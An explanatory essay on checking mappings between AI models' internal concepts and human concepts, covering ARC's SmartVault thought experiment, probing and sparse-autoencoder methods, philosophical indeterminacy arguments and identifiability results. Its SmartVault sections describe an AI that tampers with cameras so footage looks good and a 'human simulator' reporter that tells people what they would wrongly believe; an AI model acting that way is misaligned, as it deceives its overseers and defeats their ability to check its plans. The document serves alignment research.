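# Ontology identification without a correctness criterion: how a claimed match between AI concepts and human concepts could be checked

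## What a mapping between concepts is, and why checking one is hard

In AI research, an ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a machine-learning model represents the world. A person who looks into a room sees a table, a lamp and a cat. A model that predicts video of the same room has to keep track of what is there, but its training doesn't require it to use one internal quantity for the table and another for the cat. Ontology identification is the attempt to find which parts of a model's ontology correspond to which human concepts, and a mapping is any such proposed correspondence. The main reason to want one is safety. People state their wishes in terms of cats and lamps, or of injury and consent, and if an AI system plans in other terms, someone has to translate before anyone can judge its plans.

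A proposed mapping can be wrong, at least in clear cases, but it is harder to say how anyone would find out. The best-known example of this difficulty involves a diamond.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators, that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge samples of predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good.

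Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. The predictor must have accounted for the tampering, because it predicted the footage correctly and the footage depends on what happened to the camera. So the information is somewhere in its computation but not in its output. Installing more cameras helps for a while, but the owner would then be guarding the diamond against the vault's own AI, and Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on the owner staying ahead of it.

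The camera records only pixels, so the position of the diamond is what statisticians call a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. The ARC report supposes that the predictor is a Bayes net, which is a network of variables with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it. The first part of the video and the actions are given. The rest of the variables are latent, and they can be as abstract as whether the diamond is in the room or as specific as the voltage on one wire. The predictor fixes the given variables, computes a joint probability distribution over the others, and reads off the second part of the video. The human observer also has a Bayes net, with different variables, and uses it to interpret the same video. The report concedes that real neural networks are messier than this, but argues that a method for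 extracting knowledge should at least work in such a simple case.

A mapping is then a function that takes values of the predictor's variables and returns values of the human's. Suppose the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with possible values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The mapping searches these points for the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers its location, and sets the human's variable to that option. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes learning such a mapping as the core difficulty.

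This case is unusually simple because both parties have concepts of diamonds and space. An AI system might instead model the world as atoms where people think of rigid bodies. It might predict how society will change using principles about how ideas spread, without referring to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worried most about a mismatch so messy that a person couldn't recognise either side's variables as a higher-level or lower-level version of the other's.

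### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to get the mapping is to train a second output on the predictor, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Engineers train the reporter on scenes where people are sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is easy to see. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly in scenes that no person can follow.

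At least two quite different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The direct translator applies the mapping by looking up what the predictor has computed about the diamond and putting that into human terms. The human simulator ignores nearly all of the predictor's internal variables. It works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

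Let s be a state of affairs as the predictor represents it, and let v(s) be the resulting video, including the actions. Let c be the mapping into human concepts, and let h be the inference a person makes from a video. The direct translator answers from c(s), and the human simulator answers from h(v(s)). The training scenes are those that people judge correctly, meaning that c(s) and h(v(s)) agree. Here are the answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" in four scenes, with the two reporters differing only in the last.

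| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief covers the theft with a picture that slips | A picture coming loose | No | No |
| A thief covers the theft with a flawless picture | The diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

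An observer will label the flawless picture "yes", and training on that mistaken label favours the human simulator. If the training set has no such mistakes, the reporters score equally, and nobody knows which one the training process would find.

Better labels solve only part of the problem. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the scene with what really happened. These labels would rule out a reporter that imitates the observers, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts. Such a reporter might, for example, check each of the hundred software flaws a person could have thought to exploit. It would agree with every label the operator can give and still miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

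A preference for simple reporters does not reliably select the direct translator either. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model stays the same size as the predictor grows. The direct translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts, but these get longer as the predictor becomes larger and more remote from human thought. Past some point the human simulator is simpler, and the preference selects it. Christiano and colleagues tried several further penalties, including one for reporters whose answers indicate tampering in one scene but no tampering in a nearly identical scene where the traces are out of view. These penalties make the human simulator less likely to be selected but do not rule it out.

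*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from this distinction. It proposes training a language model under graders of varying quality, in the hope that the model can later answer as if an ideal grader were judging it.

Ontology identification lacks a correctness criterion, meaning a test that correct mappings pass and incorrect ones fail. Agreement with human labels is not such a test, because the human simulator passes it despite being an incorrect mapping. The ARC report considers the idea that people would know the right correspondence when they saw it, that their understanding might "click into place". But according to the report, someone would still have to describe how people would recognise it for any predictor they might face, and the report does not have that description.

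### Reading concepts out of real networks

In practice, researchers inspect a trained network, not a Bayes net. The network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers propose mappings by looking for structure in those lists. They use two tools for much of this work.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept off a network's activations. The researcher collects activations from inputs labelled "diamond present" or "diamond absent" and fits a formula to them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this formula as Wh + b, a weighted sum of the activations h plus a constant. A high score suggests that the activations contain the information, but a probe can also do well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers test for this by giving words random labels and seeing whether the probe learns those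 too. Even if the information is there, the network may not rely on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats this warning from earlier work, in which researchers deleted the direction a probe had found and measured how much the network's behaviour changed. Another difficulty is that the labels come from people. A probe trained on what observers say about the vault may have found "the diamond is present" or "an observer would think so", and both fit those labels equally well.

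A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that converts a list x of activations into a much longer list z of features and then rebuilds x from z. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives the conversion as z = σ(W(x − b) + b′), where W, b and b′ are numbers learned in training and σ keeps every feature at zero or above. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total size of the features, so that nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each active feature stands for one concept. The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a feature and decides that it means, say, "gemstones". That decision is a mapping that needs checking like any other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed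 138 studies and found that differences in design, aims and experimental settings complicate any conclusion about how well the method works.

### Work that has a checker

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, classifies research tasks by how well people can verify the results. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People are good at judging whether a picture shows a bus, for instance, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a picture of one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically flawed, so that asking more people does not help. For example, nineteenth-century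 physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

Where checking a concept mapping falls on this scale depends on the case. When the diamond is in plain view, judging whether a reporter is right is like spotting the bus. When a flawless picture hides what happened to the diamond, every observer errs in the same direction, so adding observers raises confidence without correcting the error. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in tasks of this kind to go unnoticed when AI systems do the research.

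Checking is very different in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. A sign is either right or wrong, so pointing to the line settles the dispute, however impressive the manuscript looked.

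OpenAI also said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the page that announced the release, that it was publishing versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Xena.

Even when Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it will reject any proof of it. In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with Lean code,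 and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

This is a small mapping problem inside mathematics, between symbols and what people mean by them. It is usually easy, because a competent reader can look at two lines and notice the zero, but it gets harder as the definitions get longer. When the company Axiom had its AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, the definitions behind the statement took up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the trickiest ones. The author's best evidence that the statement is the intended one is that the proof goes through, presumably because a mistake in a definition would most likely have made the theorem false.

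A reader can show that a proof is wrong by pointing out a sign error, and the proof assistant Lean can check a proof mechanically, but a mapping between concepts needs some other check. Human judgement fails in exactly the cases that matter, and a network's activations contain no definitions to compare with the intended ones. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for a check in the world that both the person and the model are describing. His hypothesis is that for most physical systems, only a small summary of the details matters to anything far away, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds, human and artificial, will learn to use approximately the same ones.

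A gear, for example, is made of an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation, so any kind of mind that wants to predict the gearbox has reason to track that angle. If diamonds and cameras are like that too, a mapping can be right or wrong about something outside both the model and its human judges. Wentworth presented this as an empirical claim and said the tools for testing it did not yet exist.

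## Whether there is a fact about which mapping is correct

Wentworth's hypothesis assumes that there is a fact about which mapping is correct. Philosophers have disputed similar assumptions since the 1920s, mostly in debates about translation and about what physical theories describe. It is easy to confuse the claim that no amount of evidence settles which mapping is correct with the claim that no fact makes one mapping correct and its rivals incorrect.

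The SmartVault illustrates only the claim about evidence. When the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers about the diamond, one of them is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Suppose instead that two researchers agree on every answer the reporter should give, but one thinks a certain internal state stands for the diamond and the other thinks it stands for the present moment in the diamond's existence. The diamond is in the room exactly when its present moment is, so no further scene will show which researcher is right, and it isn't obvious that they disagree about anything.

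### Translating a foreign physicist

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) argued that there can be no fact about which of two translations between languages is correct. He began with physics, arguing that two theories could contradict each other and still both fit all the truths about observable events at every time and place, including places where nobody was looking.

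A linguist might have to translate a foreign physicist without a dictionary. She can match his observation sentences to her own by noting what he sees when he assents to them. She has to guess at his theoretical sentences, and she checks her guesses mainly by whether the observation sentences still match. She might then find one translation on which he believes A and another on which he believes B. If one is much simpler, she will prefer it. If both are very roundabout, she may conclude that he believes neither. But if both work about equally well, showing him new data won't help, because A and B fit the same data, and asking him won't help, because he answers in the language she is trying to translate. Her choice would then depend on which translation she happened to find first.

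This goes beyond the ordinary uncertainty about which physical theory is true. The linguist may have adopted theory A as her own and still be free to translate the physicist as believing theory B.

Quine wrote that the problem "is not one of hidden facts" of the sort that brain physiology might uncover. He accepted that genuinely distinct mental states might have distinct physical mechanisms, but not that every distinction people can phrase in terms of belief has a mechanism behind it. By the same reasoning, a researcher who can see every activation in a neural network has more evidence than the linguist, but still may not be able to tell which mapping is correct. The activations can decide between two mappings if they imply different mechanisms, but not otherwise.

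The amount of indeterminacy that follows depends on how often theories have such rivals. Someone who expects rivals only in the most speculative physics has to accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine thought the problem extended to ordinary objects. Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree and thinks the degree is probably not very high.

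In Quine's best-known example, which concerns single words, a rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". The word could refer to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit, and whenever one of these is in view, so are the others. A linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but she would first have to decide which foreign expression means "the same", and she has some freedom in that choice too. Once she has decided, even arbitrarily, she can settle the rest by asking. Quine later complained that readers made too much of this example, because the whole sentence "Gavagai" has only one reasonable translation, roughly "There's a rabbit".

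Japanese provides a real case. To say "five oxen", a speaker combines a numeral, a word used in counting animals, and a word for oxen. A grammarian can treat the middle word as part of the numeral, so that the last word refers to individual oxen, or attach it to the last word and read the phrase as "five head of cattle", in which "cattle" refers to a kind of stuff. The phrase means five oxen on both readings. The blog post *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine's verdict that between these accounts "there is no question of right and wrong".

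### Shuffling the words

The mathematician M. H. A. Newman found a similar freedom in Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the unperceived world, not its qualities (*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, 1928). Two systems have the same structure when their members can be paired one to one so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. In Newman's example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line for each acquaintance, even though the dots are nothing like people.

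Newman objected that we learn almost nothing about a collection of objects from being told that some relation gives it a certain structure. Anyone can list the pairs of objects needed to produce the structure and call the list a relation, so the statement fixes only the number of objects. Russell's defenders could insist on a real relation instead of a list. Newman replied with an example of four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a structure that links a to each of the others. The relation "named by letters of different alphabets" produces that structure and is more than a list, but it tells us little about the objects. The defenders would then have to insist on an important relation, and Newman saw no way to judge the importance of relations when we know only which objects they link.

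He did allow that a statement about structure is informative when it concerns a specified relation. The same applies to work on networks. Researchers should be able to get a false result if they name the relation before seeing the activations, for example the distance between two lists of activations, whereas choosing it afterwards lets them find any structure of the right size.

Hilary Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, applied this kind of argument to language as a whole. He asked what could determine what words refer to, and considered two kinds of constraint. Operational constraints tie sentences to the results of tests, and theoretical constraints demand features such as simplicity. He argued that many interpretations satisfy both, even for someone who knows the probability of every observable result of every possible action. That paper relied on a theorem about the sizes of the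 collections that a formal theory can describe. Putnam's 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History* gives a simpler argument that every sentence keeps its truth value if someone changes what all the words refer to at once, in a coordinated way. Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, explains this with sentences such as "Nana is a cat" and "No cats are electrons".

Suppose a turntable carries a diamond past four windows, north, east, south and west, at one window per minute. A small model with four internal states predicts what a camera at the north window will record. The model cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4, and predicts a sighting only in state 1. Below are six expressions, each with its obvious reading and a shuffled reading that exchanges states 1 and 2.

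| Expression | Obvious reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "north" | State 1 | State 2 |
| "east" | State 2 | State 1 |
| "south" | State 3 | State 3 |
| "west" | State 4 | State 4 |
| "is followed by" | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→1 | 2→1, 1→3, 3→4, 4→2 |
| "the camera sees the diamond" | True in state 1 | True in state 2 |

"North is followed by east" is true under the obvious reading because the model goes from state 1 to state 2. Under the shuffled reading, "north" refers to state 2 and "east" to state 1, but "is followed by" now refers to a list of pairs that includes 2→1, so the sentence is still true. "The camera sees the diamond at north" also stays true. The same method works for all 24 ways of assigning the four windows to the four states, so we can't use a list of true sentences of any length to single out the obvious assignment.

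But the trick works only if it also changes the meanings of "is followed by" and "the camera sees the diamond", not just the names of the windows. If "is followed by" has to mean the step the model actually takes, only 4 of the 24 assignments remain, one for each window where the cycle could start. If "the camera sees the diamond" also has to mean that the model predicts a sighting, only the obvious assignment remains.

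Putnam's answer to moves of this kind is that the words "the step that the model really takes" can be reinterpreted too. David Lewis (1984), who credited Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument, replied in *Putnam's Paradox* that an interpretation has to obey the constraint itself, not just make a sentence stating it come out true. When the model runs, it goes from state 1 to state 2 whatever anyone calls that step. If Putnam's argument succeeded, it would apply equally to the word "cat" in everyday English, so it gives no reason to think that a mapping from a network into English is less determinate than English itself.

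### What could hold a mapping in place

Even when the model's inputs, steps and outputs are fixed, some bad mappings may still fit them. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) shows this for attributing beliefs and desires to a person. Two possible worlds could be the same in everything she will ever observe or do, while the parts she never sees are pleasant in world 1 and horrible in world 2. A sensible interpretation might be that she gives world 1 a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and world 2 a probability of 0.1 and a value of −10, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. Swapping both the probabilities and the values between the worlds leaves the expected value at 8. The new interpretation therefore predicts exactly the same behaviour, but under it she expects the unseen parts to be horrible and is glad of it. This problem is serious for anyone who wants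 to know an AI system's goals, because the worry is about what the system would do where nobody can see.

Lewis's remedy was that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really are alike, and that words and thoughts refer to natural properties unless something counts against it. Green things resemble each other more than "grue" things do, where grue means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Bruce the cat is a better candidate for a name to refer to than the cat-shaped portion of air and floor that follows a few steps behind him, because the density and chemical make-up of matter change sharply at Bruce's boundary. The properties of fundamental physics are the most natural, and any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of them.

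The preference for natural properties is only a default. Lewis discussed a person who could be adding or "quadding", an operation that gives the same results as addition for small numbers and gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some bound. If her behaviour so far fits both, she is adding. She could decide to quadd, but then she would have to say or think something that fits addition badly. Similarly, for the two reporters in the vault, "the diamond is present" may be a more natural concept than "an observer would think the diamond is present", but a network can learn either, so researchers have to look for evidence of the less natural one.

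The proposal is hard to use as a test because nobody can write out the definition of "cat" in terms of fundamental physics and measure its length. Nor does the preference settle every case, since Lewis conceded in a footnote to *Putnam's Paradox* that stages of rabbits might be almost as natural as rabbits, or just as natural. Van Fraassen (1997), in a reply also called *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the proposal also requires classes of things to really exist and the division between natural and arbitrary classes to be part of nature itself. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, respond to Quine with a more measurable proposal, a mathematical condition under which one agent's concept must be translatable into another's.

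Donald Davidson's principle of charity puts the constraint in the interpreter's method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his version of Quine's scenario, in which an interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and believes at the same time. Under the principle, the interpreter chooses meanings by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson still expected the interpreter to have some freedom in choosing meanings. According to González Hernández's *La inescrutabilidad de la referencia y su carácter restrictivo* (2024), he agreed with Quine that reference is inscrutable but denied that this makes ontology relative.

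Charity in its simple form would be dangerous in the vault case because it favours readings on which the AI system agrees with people, and the human simulator's answers match people's beliefs even when those beliefs are mistaken. Lewis preferred a more careful version, which attributes the beliefs that would be reasonable for someone with the subject's history, including false beliefs if that history was deceptive. For the vault's predictor, this would mean asking what it is reasonable to conclude from all the information in the predictor, including information that no observer has. That is a better question, but people can't answer it in cases they don't understand.

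*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) ties the reality of a concept to its usefulness in describing and predicting. On this view, a pattern in some data is real if a description that uses it is shorter than a list of every detail, even after adding the exceptions. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, people can follow "gliders" moving across the grid without working out each cell. An object's centre of gravity is useful in physics in a similar way. The centre of the smallest sphere around every sock Dennett ever lost is equally well defined but useless. Martínez and a colleague at the University of Barcelona later derived a criterion of this kind from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data.

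Researchers can measure compression, but it doesn't always single out one mapping. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could find different patterns in the same person's behaviour, and that there may be no deeper fact about which pattern describes the person's real beliefs. In the vault example, "where the diamond is" and "what an observer would think" both help with prediction, so both patterns are real, but that doesn't settle which one a given state in the network represents.

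Another group of theories answers that question by appealing to how a state arose and what it is for. The obvious version, that a state means whatever causes it, has trouble accounting for mistakes. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987 and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to machine learning. Suppose dogs usually activate a state, but a horse in poor light sometimes does too. If the state means whatever activates it, then it means "dog, or horse in poor light", and activating for the horse was not a mistake. To call it a mistake, a theory needs some reason why the state means only "dog". The same difficulty arises for other links in the causal chain, such as the pattern of light reflected from a dog, which also causes the state.

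Landau and Keren use this against the claim that large models are converging on the one true structure of reality. The evidence for that claim comes from scores that measure how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Even if two models arrange pictures of dogs and horses identically, the score doesn't show whether a state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light".

One response to Fodor is that a state means what it has the function of tracking. In an animal, this function comes from evolution. For example, a state has the function of tracking dogs if it helped the animal's ancestors because it responded to dogs. Critics of this view imagine Swampman, a perfect copy of a human created by accident in a lightning strike. He has no ancestors, so his brain states would have no function and mean nothing, even though they work exactly like an ordinary person's. The philosopher Nicholas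 Shea allows functions to come from learning as well, so Swampman's states would acquire meaning as he acted and learned from the results. The theory can then apply to networks, which did not evolve but do learn from feedback.

It still can't separate concepts that training never separated, such as the diamond's presence and an observer's belief that it is present. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the network uses the state, which may be more informative. If a later part of the network uses the state to predict the reading of a hidden scale under the pedestal, then of these two interpretations, only the diamond's presence explains why the predictions succeed.

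### Four possible verdicts

Whether there is a fact about which mapping is correct may depend on the concept. Some concepts may have exactly one correct mapping, as the turntable's windows do once the model's own steps and predictions are fixed. A test can then measure a proposed mapping's error rate on cases where someone knows the right answer by other means. Whether the diamond is in the vault is also a question with one correct answer, but in the scenes that matter most, nobody knows that answer independently.

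For other concepts there may be several equally good mappings. Suppose the turntable gets a second camera at the south window, and the model predicts only whether either camera sees the diamond. It now predicts a sighting in states 1 and 3. Two mappings fit its steps and its predictions, the obvious one and one that exchanges north with south and east with west. A test can measure how many mappings fit and on which questions they disagree. These two mappings give the same answer to "Is the diamond in front of a camera?", so an owner who wants to know only that can use either. To choose which window to open to take out the diamond, the owner needs more evidence, such as a record that engineers always started the model in state 1 with the diamond at the north window.

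Mathematics has harmless cases of this sort. Quine mentions an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman about two ways to define numbers as sets. John von Neumann defined each number as the set of all smaller numbers, which makes 3 a member of 5. Ernst Zermelo defined each number after zero as the set containing only the number before it, so 3 is not a member of 5. The definitions agree on all of arithmetic, and nobody outside set theory asks whether one number is a member of another. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, gives a simpler example, a physical theory with the words "electron" and "molecule" swapped throughout. The sentences of the new version contradict those of the old, but the two versions differ only in wording.

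Rival mappings are harmless if they never lead to different decisions in any case that matters. This condition is demanding because a finite test covers only some of those cases, and the vault's two reporters do not meet it.

A mapping may also be correct only for a particular use. "Injury" might need one boundary for a doctor deciding whom to treat first and another for a court deciding on compensation, and a model's internal states could match one boundary and not the other. *Constituting What Counts* takes a similar position about AI in general, arguing that engineers should aim for a meeting point between human and machine pictures of the world, where the model's reasoning stays answerable to what people care about, rather than for a model with the right ontology. If this is right, anyone testing a mapping has to specify its purpose and measure how good the resulting decisions are, and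 has to test it again before relying on it for a different purpose.

There may also be no good mapping, as when Quine's linguist finds every translation so roundabout that she gives up attributing either theory to the physicist. A model that predicts how a society will change might contain nothing that even roughly corresponds to "consent". Researchers can measure whether the best mapping they find predicts the model's behaviour better than an arbitrary mapping of the same complexity. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that no good mapping exists, but the evidence is weak because they have searched only the kinds of mapping they thought to try.

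## Tests that too many mappings pass

Passing a test is evidence for a mapping only if wrong mappings would usually fail it, so it is worth comparing a mapping with arbitrary ones even when it looks good. Comparing with a random network is also useful, because such a network has learned no concepts. Researchers have made these comparisons for several popular methods since 2018, and in many cases the wrong mapping or the random network scored about as well as the proposed mapping or the trained network.

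### Two descriptions of the same pictures

Suppose a camera photographs a diamond on a long shelf. Only the diamond's position along the shelf, z₁, and the lamp's brightness, z₂, vary between pictures. They are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A model has to find these latent variables from the unlabeled pictures.

One model might find z₁ and z₂. Another might find the same two axes rotated by 45 degrees:

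u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

| Picture | Position z₁ | Brightness z₂ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond right of centre, average light | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Diamond in the centre, bright light | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Diamond right of centre, bright light | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The new variables have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so they are also standard Gaussians. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this makes them independent. The original variables can be recovered exactly, since z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. The second model can therefore give every picture the same probability as the first, so no number of further pictures can distinguish them. But the second model has no single variable for the diamond's position, because moving the diamond changes both u₁ and u₂.

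*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem is general. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to replace them with new variables that have the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones. Gaussians are the easiest case. For other distributions, one can convert each variable to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back.

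Extra assumptions can rule out the rotation. If the latents are independent but not Gaussian, and the data are a linear mixture of them, requiring independence is enough. Two independent uniform variables, for example, fill a square. After a 45-degree turn the square stands on a corner, so when one coordinate is at its maximum the other must be near zero, which makes them dependent. The latents are then identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions leave only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling the variables. Identifiability fails again if the mixture can be nonlinear, because the percentile trick can then be used.

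Data from several environments can also help. Suppose some of the pictures come from a second room with a longer shelf, where the variance of z₁ is 4 and everything else is the same. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ there is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Requiring the latents to be independent in both rooms rules out every rotation except those that only swap the axes or reverse their direction. Nonlinear distortions are harder to exclude and generally take more environments. Labels work more directly. If someone records the true position of the diamond in a few dozen pictures, z₁ matches the records perfectly, while u₁ correlates with them at only 0.71. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) sorts the remedies into explicit supervision, implicit supervision and inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. In philosophy, Lewis's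 preference for natural properties resembles an inductive bias.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to test whether the theorem's problem also arises in practice. They combined six methods for separating latent variables with six settings of each, 50 random seeds (numbers that fix a model's random starting point) and seven sets of images whose true variables they knew. The seed and the setting affected the results more than the method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without looking at the true variables.

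### A consistency test for what a model knows

A trained language model offers more evidence than a set of pictures, because researchers can see its activations. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed using these activations to find out what a model knows without human labels. Avoiding human labels was attractive because, as in the vault example, labels from people who can be fooled favour the human simulator.

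Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the activations for each text and outputs a probability that it is true, p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that always outputs 0.5 scores 0 on the first term and 0.25 on the second, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0 and 0.01. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than its knowledge would have this structure.

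Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, suppose h is 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the score is a perfect 0. The proof does not show that training would find this probe, or that a probe reading real activations could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, with 50 seeds for each method.

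In one experiment, the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt asking whether a film review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of them had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some with 100% accuracy. In another experiment, the prompt described a character named Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had picked at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. Two standard techniques that don't use consistency, clustering and principal component analysis, failed in the same ways. This suggests all three methods were finding whatever stood out most in the activations.

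In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and then asked about a new text on which she had given no opinion. When the text was about a company, almost half of the consistency probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The two standard techniques still mostly gave the correct answer.

Burns suggested in reply to the general worry that only a few features in a model might behave like beliefs, so someone could list them all and work out which is the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people is useful for predicting internet text, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as knowledge is, so adding more rules of logic to the test would not rule them out. Even the label "Alice's opinion" is uncertain,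 because a feature that only detects whether the prompt uses the same word, "positive" or "negative", both times would explain the results equally well.

### Swapping activations

A probe can do well on information the network never uses, so a more demanding test changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose someone claims that a network carries out a certain algorithm and that a certain group of neurons holds the result of its middle step. To test this, they run the network on one input and save that group's activations. Then they run it on a different input, paste in the saved activations, and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give if its middle result had been swapped in the same way. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

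Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and had two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be broken into steps in many ways, such as "at least one input is 1, and they are not both 1" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that got a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

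They also worked in the other direction, first finding 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted the neurons in each part as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per part consistent with the activations, or about 45,500 in all. No network had just one interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700.

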